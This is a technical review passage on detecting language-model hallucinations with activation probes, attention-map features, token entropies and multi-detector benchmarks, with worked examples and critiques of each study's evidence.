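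Zhang and colleagues reason that the balance between using the context and retrieving stored facts should differ when a model hallucinates. A single layer's score has an AUROC of up to 0.77 on HaluEval. But one of their experiments casts doubt on the explanation. When they weighted every token equally instead of by attention, the probe still scored between 0.77 and 0.80 on Gemma 2, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for the full version. Most of the signal therefore comes from how evenly the change spreads over the tokens' directions, and the comparison with attention adds only a little.

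The scores also don't show where an error is. When asked for the area of a business district, a model answered "18.5 hectares", but the right answer was 100. The probe, applied to each token, gave "hectares" a 4% chance of being right and "8" a 99% chance, although the unit was correct and the number was wrong. Zhang and colleagues count this as a successful detection. That is defensible for the answer as a whole, because the hidden state at "hectares" also reflects the number before it. But a user who looked only at the flagged word would correct the unit instead of the number.

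*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) combines the two approaches for systems that retrieve documents before answering. It applies a semantic entropy probe before and after the feed-forward network and treats the difference as a measure of how much stored knowledge influenced the answer. Wang reports accuracy gains of 3–10% over ReDeEP, the detector that SEReDeEP modifies. This result comes from a single-author preprint and needs independent confirmation.

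### Attention patterns

Attention can also be a signal on its own. For every token, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it. The table of these weights is the head's attention map.

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treat an attention map as a network in which tokens are points and attention weights are links. The eigenvalues of the network's Laplacian, a matrix that describes its links, can reveal bottlenecks. The researchers hypothesize that hallucinations are related to bottlenecks that disturb the flow of information between tokens.

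The eigenvalues are easy to compute because a token cannot attend to later tokens. Every entry on one side of the matrix's diagonal is therefore zero, and the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries. Each one is the average attention that a token receives from itself and later tokens, minus its attention to itself. The method, LapEigvals, takes the largest eigenvalues from every head in every layer, compresses them to 512 numbers and fits a logistic regression to graded answers.

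*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) drops the subtraction and uses only the average attention a token receives, called its sink score. An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention despite having little meaning, such as the marker at the start of a text. The paper's method, SinkProbe, keeps the highest sink scores from every head.

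The two methods can rank the same tokens differently. Suppose a head processes three tokens. The first can attend only to itself, with weight 1. The second gives 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to itself. The third gives 0.7 to the first, 0.1 to the second and 0.2 to itself. The sink scores are 0.83, 0.15 and 0.20, while the eigenvalues are −0.17, −0.05 and 0. The first token has the highest sink score and the lowest eigenvalue. Its eigenvalue can never be above zero, because its attention to itself is always 1. LapEigvals therefore tends to discard the token that SinkProbe usually ranks first. The 2026 paper reports that this leading sink carries a strong signal on its own.

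The 2026 paper proposes that sinks are linked to hallucination because a hallucinating model stops drawing broadly on its input and relies on a few tokens and its general expectations. But most sinks have little effect, because what a head passes on depends on the attention weight multiplied by a vector for the token attended to, and this vector is usually small for sinks. The sinks that mattered most to the probe tended to have large vectors, so they do influence the model's computation. This pattern did not hold in every layer, and the researchers stress that it is a correlation. They suggest suppressing sinks to see whether hallucinations become rarer.

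SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, with scores between 0.76 and 0.90 on models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Most of its leads were around 1%, which is too small to mean much, because the score of a single method can vary by more than that between papers. On NQ-Open, LapEigvals fell from 0.827 in the 2025 paper to 0.787 in the 2026 one with Llama 3.1 8B, and rose from 0.693 to 0.736 with Llama 3.2 3B. Changes in the experimental set-up evidently affect the score more than the choice between these two methods does.

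Both papers compare their methods only with others that use attention maps, so the results don't show whether attention is a better source than hidden states or output probabilities. Like the ICR Probe, both methods are trained on graded answers. They may be measuring uncertainty, but they could also be using anything else in the attention maps that separates right answers from wrong ones, such as the topic. In the 2025 paper, LapEigvals's performance dropped on unseen datasets about as much as that of the other attention-based methods.

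### Token entropies as a control

A detector that reads activations should beat one that uses only the output probabilities, since those probabilities are already computed from the last hidden state. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* provides the Calibrated Entropy Score, which uses only output probabilities and can serve as a control.

The method computes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at every position in one answer. When the context leaves only a few plausible next tokens, the entropy is low, and when the model has little to go on, it should rise. The method then compares the answer's average and maximum entropy with the token entropies in a reference set of answers:

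CES = √(F(average) × F(maximum))

F(z) is the share of reference tokens with entropy z or lower. If an answer's average token entropy is higher than that of 80% of the reference tokens, and its maximum is higher than that of 98%, the score is √(0.80 × 0.98) ≈ 0.89. The score includes the maximum because a false sentence can be predictable except at one point, such as the year of a dissertation. Across 80 combinations of model and dataset, the typical gap in average token entropy between right and wrong answers was only about 0.19 standard deviations.

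The reference set can consist of only the answers graded as correct, or of all answers, ungraded. The ungraded version did at least as well, and it beat semantic entropy in 72% of the combinations while using one answer instead of several. But semantic entropy was a much weaker baseline here than in the *Nature* study. With Llama 3 8B, its AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with an average of 0.79 in the earlier work. The reference-set score also becomes unreliable for answers shorter than about ten tokens, and it can't detect errors that the model makes with full confidence.

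The same paper compares the score with embedding regression, the type of classifier that Farquhar and colleagues trained on hidden states. Embedding regression was slightly better overall, by 0.017 in AUROC. With Llama 3 8B, it scored much higher on TriviaQA (0.86 to 0.72) but much lower on the maths problems of GSM8K (0.56 to 0.69). The comparison doesn't show what activations add, because the paper also reports embedding regression for GPT-4o mini. OpenAI does not share that model's hidden states, so at least some of the embeddings must come from a different model.

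Zhang and colleagues' results are more informative. Averaged over all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the semantic entropy probe scored 0.685 and length-normalized entropy 0.678, so predicting entropy from activations did almost no better than using the output probabilities. The correctness probe and the ICR Probe did much better, at 0.76 and 0.79, but they were also trained on graded answers, so the gain could come from the activations, the grades or both. A fairer control would be a classifier trained on the same grades but given only token probabilities. *From Tokens to Semantics* describes one candidate, HALT, which learns how token probabilities change over an answer.

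## Probes trained to tell true claims from false ones

A truthfulness probe is trained on statements labeled true or false, whereas a semantic entropy probe is trained on how much a model's answers disagree, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. A truthfulness probe could therefore, in principle, catch a false dissertation title that the model repeats ten times out of ten, but it relies on the labeler's judgment of what is true.

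### The first classifiers

The best-known early example is SAPLMA, the correctness probe in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. To build it, Azaria and Mitchell (2023, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*) collected 6,084 short statements, about half of them false. Most came from tables of facts about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies. They turned table rows into true statements, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by substituting a value from another row, such as 34. They used ChatGPT to generate a sixth set, of well-known scientific facts and their opposites.

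Azaria and Mitchell fed each statement to a model, saved the hidden state at the last token and trained a small neural network to predict whether the statement was true. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so the network couldn't succeed just by learning what true sentences about a particular topic look like. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give 50%. With Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models' training data contained less text about the elements.

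The same network scored only 54% when it used sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, which suggests that it needed more than the statements' wording. However, the false statements were made by swapping the correct value for a different one, so a network could score above chance by learning that common values tend to be true. Suppose half of the companies in a table are American and the rest come from many different countries. The true statements name the United States half the time, but the false ones do so only about a quarter of the time, because a swap can never give an American company its own country.

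The classifier did worse on sentences that OPT wrote itself, though in theory it should work on them too. A hidden state depends only on the model's weights and the text so far, so it is essentially the same whether the model writes a sentence or reads it. On 245 sentences written by OPT, the classifier's accuracy was at most 64%, partly because it called about 70% of them true. Raising the cut-off for calling a sentence true from 0.5 to about 0.88 brought accuracy to 71%. GPT-4, a much stronger model, reached 84% by judging the text alone.

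Some of the scores also depend heavily on phrasing. The classifier gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a 99% chance of being true, but "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" only 5%, although Azaria and Mitchell count both as true. They trained it only on affirmative statements, and according to *Truth is Universal* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that it fails on negated ones. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) retests it on transformed statements and concludes that such representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance. Researchers still use the method. For example, *LUMOS* (2026) uses it to score all four options of a multiple-choice question and takes the highest-scoring one as the model's answer.

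These experiments concern falsehood rather than lying, despite the title of the 2023 paper, because they don't test whether the model had a reason to mislead.

### What a linear probe computes

Azaria and Mitchell's network has three hidden layers, but later researchers found that a much simpler classifier can also separate true statements from false ones:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Semantic entropy probes use the same formula, p = σ(w·h + b). Here h is the hidden state at one token, w is the list of weights, and w·h is the weighted sum of the numbers in h. The constant b shifts that sum, and the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the result into a probability, p. Training adjusts only w and b. For example, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −1.0) and b = −0.2, then w·h + b = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6, and p is about 0.65.

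h is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and w is a direction in that space. The probe measures how far h lies along w and ignores every other direction. Training finds the w that best separates the labelled examples. If the labels are "true" and "false" and the probe works well, researchers call w a truth direction, though it contains no facts and the model may never use it when producing its next word.

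### Looking for truth without labels

Labels are unreliable when nobody knows the right answer or when human graders share the model's misconceptions. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a truth direction without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, answers each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It takes the hidden state for each version and subtracts the average over all the "Yes" versions or all the "No" versions, so that the final word itself doesn't dominate. It then trains a linear probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that make this loss small:

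[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues evaluated the probe with whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

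Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own output probabilities, adjusted so that both answers came up equally often, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, as one would expect if the method found information in the model's activations that its answers didn't reflect. Most of the other models were robust to the misleading prompts, so they couldn't show the same contrast.

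*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes/no property of the questions, so a low loss is little evidence that the probe has found knowledge. Suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with more than ten words, and the reverse for all others. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero, although the probe has learned nothing about the answers.

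The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training finds them, so the researchers tested this in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, prompts that asked whether film reviews were positive and ended at random in "Banana" or "Shed". The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", some of them perfectly.

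In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's. This could mean that the model represents what Alice believes or, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out, that the probe only detects whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepts the diagnosis and proposes a fix. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. Probes trained with labels worked well in all of the 2023 experiments, so labels do help a probe ignore an obvious distraction, but they can't help it ignore one that tends to occur together with the label.

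### Labelling a long answer token by token

Most of these methods classify a statement or answer as a whole, but a long answer may contain a correct name, an invented date and a real journal with a made-up page range. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score every token as the model writes it.

The researchers started with prompts that invite detail, such as requests for biographies, research summaries with references and accounts of court cases. They collected 8,000 long answers for each of the models in the main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Sonnet 4, with access to web search, picked out the names, dates, places, quantities and citations in each answer and checked them. It labelled each of these entities "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers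 counted the last two as hallucinated and gave every token in an entity the entity's label.

The probe uses the formula above, with h taken from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. Training it on every token separately would penalize some correct scores, because an entity's label often applies to only part of it. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. If the probe gives "02" a score of 0.9 and "born" 0.05, token-by-token training would penalize the low score on "born".

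Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses. The first treats each token separately and gives tokens inside entities ten times the weight of the rest. The second uses only the highest-scoring token in each entity, so the probe has to give a high score to just one token in a false entity but low scores to every token in a true one. Training starts with the first loss, which gives the probe more to learn from, and gradually shifts to the second.

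A stronger version of the probe uses LoRA, a technique that adds small sets of trainable weights to a model's layers, so training the probe also changes the model. Without a KL penalty, which keeps the model's output probabilities close to the original ones, this training lowered the 8B model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 70.9% to 63.4%. With the penalty, the score was 71.2%, and detection barely changed.

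These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Perplexity here measures how improbable the model found the token it wrote.

| Test set | Token perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
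| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.780 | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The lead on long answers is large, and HealthBench was not in the training data. Asking the models whether one of their sentences contained a hallucination also worked poorly on long answers, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.68.

For the semantic entropy score in this comparison, Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before an entity, sampled ten continuations and measured how much they differed. This score also reflects uncertainty about what to mention next, which the version Farquhar and colleagues designed for biographies was meant to avoid by turning each claim into questions. The gap between 0.71 and 0.87 therefore probably overstates a probe's advantage over the best sampling method, though the question-based method would be far too slow to run while the model writes.

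The TriviaQA figures come from an easier test than usual, because it included only questions that a model answered correctly all five times or incorrectly all five times. This excludes questions like the sotorasib one, which the model gets right only some of the time. The linear probe did not always score highest. On the smaller Llama model, token entropy scored higher on TriviaQA (0.938 to 0.918), and semantic entropy scored slightly higher on MATH (0.852 to 0.845).

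### Transfer to mathematics and to other models' text

The MATH result is surprising, since the probes were trained to spot false entities and a worked solution contains almost none. Obeso and colleagues gave each solution the score of its highest-scoring token and suggest that the probes picked up a broader signal of correctness. Length may explain part of the result, because harder problems tend to need longer solutions, and a longer solution has more chances to contain a high-scoring token. But length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since token entropy, scored in the same way, reached only 0.689 on the larger model.

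A probe also works on text that a different model wrote. In tests of LoRA probes trained on five models, each model read the others' answers, and its probe's AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the value on that model's own answers. A developer could therefore check a closed model's output with a probe on an open model, though this would require processing the text a second time.

This weakens the case that the probe detects the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer. When Llama processes an answer written by Gemma, Llama's hidden states can't contain Gemma's uncertainty. They may contain Llama's own uncertainty, which probably covers many of the same facts because both models were trained on similar text. The probe may instead respond to features of the text that any model would represent. Probes on larger models did better on answers from all the models, which fits the idea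 that a probe draws on the knowledge of the model it is attached to, but larger models also have larger LoRA adapters, which could also explain the improvement.

Probes transferred less well from short answers to long ones than from long to short. Linear probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, and adding more trivia questions didn't close the gap. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on trivia. A good result on short questions, which most of the studies so far rely on, is therefore a poor guide to how a probe will do on a long report.

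### What it misses

Even with an AUROC of 0.9, the LoRA probe makes a noticeable number of mistakes in use. Suppose an answer contains 40 true entities and 10 false ones. If the threshold is set so that the probe flags 10% of the true entities, it flags four true entities and about seven false ones, and misses the other three or so.

Obeso and colleagues also let a probe stop the model from answering. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. When the system replaced an answer with an abstention as soon as the probe scored any token above 0.5, the model attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, and right answers from about 212 to 96. The researchers consider this loss of right answers too great for practical use.

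Some errors have no false entity to flag, such as when a text attributes a real thesis to the wrong real person. The annotator could still mark an entity as wrong in its context, and it sometimes labelled a longer phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". But it did so inconsistently, and the researchers list these relational errors as a main limitation. The labels also don't target faulty reasoning or contradictions of a document in the prompt.

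### Claims that span several tokens

A linear probe scores each hidden state separately, which suits errors with a definite location, such as the last digits of a year. The truth of "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", however, depends on whether this particular person was elected that year. The probe can detect an error here only if the model has already combined information about the person, the honour and the date in one token's hidden state, in a form that w picks up.

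An attention-based probe can collect evidence from several tokens. It adds a second vector, q, which decides how much each token counts:

aᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)

p = σ(Σᵢ aᵢ(w·hᵢ) + b)

The weights aᵢ sum to 1 over the claim's tokens. Suppose the three tokens of a true claim have w·h values of 2, −1 and −1, and those of a false claim have values of 2, 1 and 1. Taking the highest value gives 2 for both claims, so it can't distinguish them. If the learned q gives the first token a weight of 0.1 and the other two 0.45 each, the weighted sums are −0.7 for the true claim and 1.1 for the false one. With b = 0, the scores are 0.33 and 0.75.

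An attention-based probe has an advantage over a linear probe with a maximum because it separates choosing tokens from scoring them. The linear probe uses w for both, whereas the attention-based probe can learn to discount the first word of a claim, which often scores high for no good reason. Several sets of attention weights, followed by a small network, could also respond to a particular combination of name and date. However, the probe can't score the whole claim until the claim ends, and its additional parameters make it easier to fit noise in the labels.

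Obeso and colleagues compared only linear and LoRA probes. LoRA may bring a similar benefit, because the added weights can change how the model itself moves information between tokens. The LoRA probe beat the linear probe by 0.04 on LongFact for both Llama models, which fits this explanation, but it also has far more trainable weights, which could account for the difference.

### What the probe learns from an outsider's labels

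The labels in this study record what Claude concluded after searching the web, so a probe trained on them estimates the chance that Claude would reject an entity. This is related to whether the entity is false, but the two can differ.

Obeso and colleagues tested how accurately Claude labels entities as true or hallucinated. A person who independently checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a second test, the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If 20 of every 100 entities in an answer are false, these rates would give about 16 correct flags and 13 mistaken ones, so nearly half of the "hallucinated" labels would be on true entities. The real share depends on how often the models err, and facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to check than most.

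The mistaken flags probably fall more often on specific or obscure claims. Claude's instructions were to be "skeptical and cautious about highly specific or obscure claims" and to answer "Insufficient Information" when it could not confirm something. If a model gives the correct title of an obscure dissertation but the search finds no page that mentions it, the title gets the same label as an invented one, and training pushes the probe to give it a high score.

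At least three things could help a probe predict a checker's verdict on a claim. The first is the model's doubt, since a model that is unsure of a date is more likely to get it wrong. The second is how obscure the topic is. Models make more mistakes about little-known people, and a checker finds fewer sources about them, so a probe that only recognized obscure topics would be right fairly often. The third is style, since exact page ranges, round statistics and confident lists of awards may be false more often than plain statements, whatever the model has stored about them. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) decided not to train on sentences the model had written because the classifier could learn which types of sentence tend to be true, even though they expected such training to give much higher accuracy.

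Nothing in the training loss favours a probe that tracks the model's doubt over one that tracks a claim's rarity or difficulty, or the checker's habits. The test on long answers can't separate these either, because its labels come from the same checker, so a probe can score well by learning the checker's habits. Relabelling 224 answers with Claude Opus 4 changed the AUROC by only about 0.01, but that model is from the same family as the checker and may well share its habits. TriviaQA and MATH offer better evidence because they have their own reference answers. The probes' success there shows that they learned more than Claude's habits, but they may still be tracking rarity or difficulty, which also predict real errors.

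More careful fact-checking would remove the mistaken flags but not solve this problem, because even a perfect checker establishes only what is true. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues note that there is no well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows. Calderon and colleagues' behavioural tests of storage and recall come closer, but they need a source passage and several questions per fact, and nobody has written such questions for most of the names and dates in a long answer.

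## Errors the detectors catch and errors they miss

Most comparisons so far come from papers that introduced one of the detectors they compared. These papers also use different models, questions and numbers of samples, so it is hard to tell whether a detector scored higher because it is better or because its test was easier. Benchmarks that score many detectors on the same answers help with this, but they still average over every kind of error, and a detector with a good average can miss one kind almost entirely.

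### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Eight of the datasets test question answering, and the rest cover answers based on retrieved documents, summarization, maths, science, code, calls to software tools, and reading comprehension in several languages. Four open models produced the responses, and GPT-4o mini labelled each one correct, hallucinated or an abstention. The scores exclude abstentions. The detectors that rely on sampling all used the same five extra answers per question, drawn at temperature 1.

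The table gives AUROCs averaged over the 17 datasets for eight of the detectors. Verbalized confidence is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. SelfCheckGPT measures how strongly the sampled answers contradict the main one. In self-evaluation, the model judges whether its own answer is correct, as in P(True) but without seeing other samples. MIND, like SAPLMA, is a small neural network trained on hidden states.

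| Detector | Signal | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | Text | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction version) | Samples | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | Samples and their probabilities | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Self-evaluation | Probability of the model's verdict | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
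| Contrast-Consistent Search | Hidden states | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| MIND | Hidden states | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

SAPLMA or MIND, which both use activations, had the highest average on every model. But as a group, the eight methods that use activations scored about the same as the five that use probabilities. The first group averaged between 0.65 and 0.69, depending on the model, and the second between 0.65 and 0.68. Contrast-Consistent Search, which also uses activations and is designed to find truth without labels, came close to last.

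Li and colleagues trained both SAPLMA and MIND on graded answers from the benchmark's own training data, while the text and probability methods were not fitted to it. Their lead may therefore come partly from the grades, and it may shrink on unfamiliar questions, as in earlier transfer tests. The benchmark also includes a "semantic entropy probe", but trains it on hallucination labels instead of entropy. The probe's averages, between 0.62 and 0.78, therefore do not test the idea that Kossen and colleagues proposed.

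Semantic entropy did much worse here than its average of 0.79 in the *Nature* study. This seems to be partly because the benchmark draws five samples instead of ten, uses a smaller entailment model, and weights each sample by its total probability, with no mention of a correction for length. If two samples have total log-probabilities of −20 and −25, their weights are 99.3% and 0.7%, so the entropy is close to zero even if they contradict each other. Gaps this large are common between long answers. On maths problems, where the answers include worked steps, semantic entropy scored 0.51 and 0.52 on the two Llama models, barely better than guessing. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.81 and 0.77 on those problems with the same five samples, so the samples evidently contained information that this version of the entropy calculation lost.

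### How stable is the ranking?

The ranking changes with the model and the task. Self-evaluation came third on both Qwen models, behind SAPLMA and MIND, but ninth on Llama 3.2 3B. EigenScore, which measures the spread of hidden states across sampled answers, scored 0.77 on code with Llama 3.2 3B and 0.54 with Qwen3 14B. On tool calls with Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA reached 0.93. On summaries, no detector reached 0.70 with any of the four models.

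Some of this variation is noise. On HotpotQA with Qwen3 8B, self-evaluation scored 0.97 and SAPLMA 0.95, but MIND scored only 0.58, although MIND and SAPLMA are similar networks. Every score in that column is a multiple of 1/128, which would happen if the test set had only 64 pairs of a wrong and a right answer (for example, eight wrong answers and eight right ones). In a test set that small, one changed label could move a score by several points.

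The weak detectors may also look better than they are. The benchmark reports more than 1,000 AUROCs for single datasets, and none is below 0.5, although many are barely above it. A detector with no signal should fall below 0.5 about half the time. The benchmark therefore probably uses each score in whichever direction works better, which would hide any detector that ranks answers backwards.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detection methods on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions from each of three domains, for a total of 600 answers. Across all 600, self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.688, and agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.638. Semantic entropy, a judge model and a third method tended to give right answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. Reversing a score would correct this in principle, but a user needs graded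 answers to know which scores to reverse.

The reversal may partly come from pooling the domains, whose hallucination rates differed by up to a factor of 37. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions wrong in a domain where its answers are short and vary little, and 10% wrong in a domain where its answers are long and vary a lot. Wrong answers would then have lower entropy on average than right ones in the pooled data, even if they have higher entropy within each domain. With so few answers and such small models, Cherif's result is a reason to check a detector on one's own data rather than evidence that semantic entropy fails on small models in general.

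### Languages with little training data

A model's accuracy usually falls in languages that are rare in its training data. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors also get worse in those languages. They tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They used translated questions about capitals, countries and official languages, and multiple-choice questions in science and the humanities, which were not available in Urdu.

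In one example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly names Mertzon as the capital of Irion County, Texas, when asked in English or German. It answers Albemarle when asked in Hindi and Harbor Beach when asked in Bengali. The model has stored the fact but fails to retrieve it in those two languages.

Datta and colleagues compared two sampling methods, semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, with a classifier trained on the model's internal signals at the first token of its answer. From English to other languages, the detectors' AUROC often dropped several times less than the model's accuracy did, and in some cases AUROC rose. The classifier beat both sampling methods.

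AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so a detector with a similar AUROC in two languages can still miss more errors in one than in the other. Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors in both English and Bengali. If 20 of every 100 English answers and 60 of every 100 Bengali answers are wrong, it misses 4 errors per 100 answers in English and 12 in Bengali.

The labels were also less reliable outside English. About 90% of the translations that the researchers checked were correct, and the text-matching rule used to grade answers matched human grades over 88% of the time in other languages, compared with over 95% in English. A classifier trained in the same language could learn to recognize some of these grading mistakes. It could also learn which answers tend to be right, since questions about official languages have few plausible answers. Neither shortcut would help it in another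 language, and classifiers trained only on English did poorly elsewhere. Training on a mixture that included the target language narrowed the gap. Developers therefore need graded answers in every language in which the detector will run.

### Detection by type of error

These averages don't show which errors a detector catches. Kim and colleagues tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They sorted the errors with their rephrasing test, so "confabulation" here means an answer that stays wrong and confident under every condition tried. The table covers the seven methods that use a measure of uncertainty. Its lower half shows how the results change when the test conditions include an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

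| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the "I don't know" instruction** | | | |
| Share of errors | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Mean hallucination score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Errors missed | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| **With the instruction** | | | |
| Share of errors | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Mean hallucination score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Errors missed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

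Without the instruction, the detectors missed confabulations about as often as they missed semantic illusions. With it, they missed half of the confabulations that remained. In both cases, they gave the highest scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure because an answer that admits doubt does not mislead. They also warn that a detector can look good by flagging such answers.

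That criticism seems too harsh for the lower half of the table. Each label applies to a question rather than a single answer, so a question is labelled "expressed uncertainty" if the model expresses doubt under any one condition. The detectors are applied only to the answer to the original prompt, which stays the same when the test adds a condition. Without the instruction, only 2% of errors fell into this category, so the original answer can have expressed doubt in at most 2% of errors. Nearly all of the 32% in the lower half must therefore be confident false answers to questions on which the model would express doubt if invited to, and a detector should flag those answers.

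The persistent errors can be divided into two groups by whether the model says "I don't know" when the instruction allows it. Where it does, the detectors give its confident false answers an average score of about 0.57 and miss about 31% of them. Where it still answers, the average score is 0.42 and the detectors miss about half. The detectors seem to pick up doubt that the answer doesn't express, but they are weakest where the model shows no doubt under any instruction.

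The evidence for this is thin. The 50.4% miss rate is an average across seven methods with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points, so its standard error is about 13 points. It covers only 4% of the errors, from two fairly small models. The miss rate also depends on where each method sets its threshold. A method that flagged every answer would miss no errors, and the averages for the three types of error don't include how often the methods flagged correct answers.

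Kim and colleagues also grouped the methods by the source of their uncertainty signal. Methods based on the model's wording were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations. Methods based on activations found more confabulations than the other uncertainty methods did, and found them more easily than they found semantic illusions, however many rephrasings the researchers used for labelling. This result is the most direct evidence so far that activations help detect persistent errors.

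This result rests on only four methods, however, and two of them also belong to other groups, one to the verbal group and one to the semantic group. The grouping is also debatable. It places SinkProbe among the activation-based uncertainty methods but LapEigvals among those that use no uncertainty, although both train a classifier on almost the same attention statistics. With so few methods, moving one to another group could change the result.

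### Errors that a model repeats

Errors that persist across rephrasings can still vary from sample to sample, and the reverse also occurs. The typical semantic illusion persisted through most rephrasings, although semantic illusions sound like unstable errors. The median share of rephrasings that produced the right answer was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. The model might well give the same false answer every time under the original wording.

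Sampling fails on errors that a model repeats consistently. Suppose a model gives one false title with probability 0.97. Ten samples will all agree about 74% of the time, and semantic entropy will then be zero, just as it would be for a correct title that the model gives every time. Drawing more samples helps little, because the true entropy is only about 0.13 nats if the remaining probability goes to one other title.

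A better formula for the spread of answers wouldn't help detect false answers that a model gives consistently. If a model gives a true answer to one question and a false answer to another, both with probability 0.97, any score based only on those probabilities must treat the two alike. Telling them apart requires other information, such as an outside source, a second model, or an activation pattern that differs between the two cases.

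A detector's overall AUROC can hide this blind spot because it is a weighted average over the different kinds of wrong answer. Suppose 70% of a model's errors vary between samples, and a detector separates them from right answers with an AUROC of 0.90. The other 30% are self-consistent, and on those the detector does no better than chance, at 0.50. The overall AUROC is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.78, close to the figure for semantic entropy in the *Nature* study. A detector that is moderately good at catching both kinds of error could have the same score.

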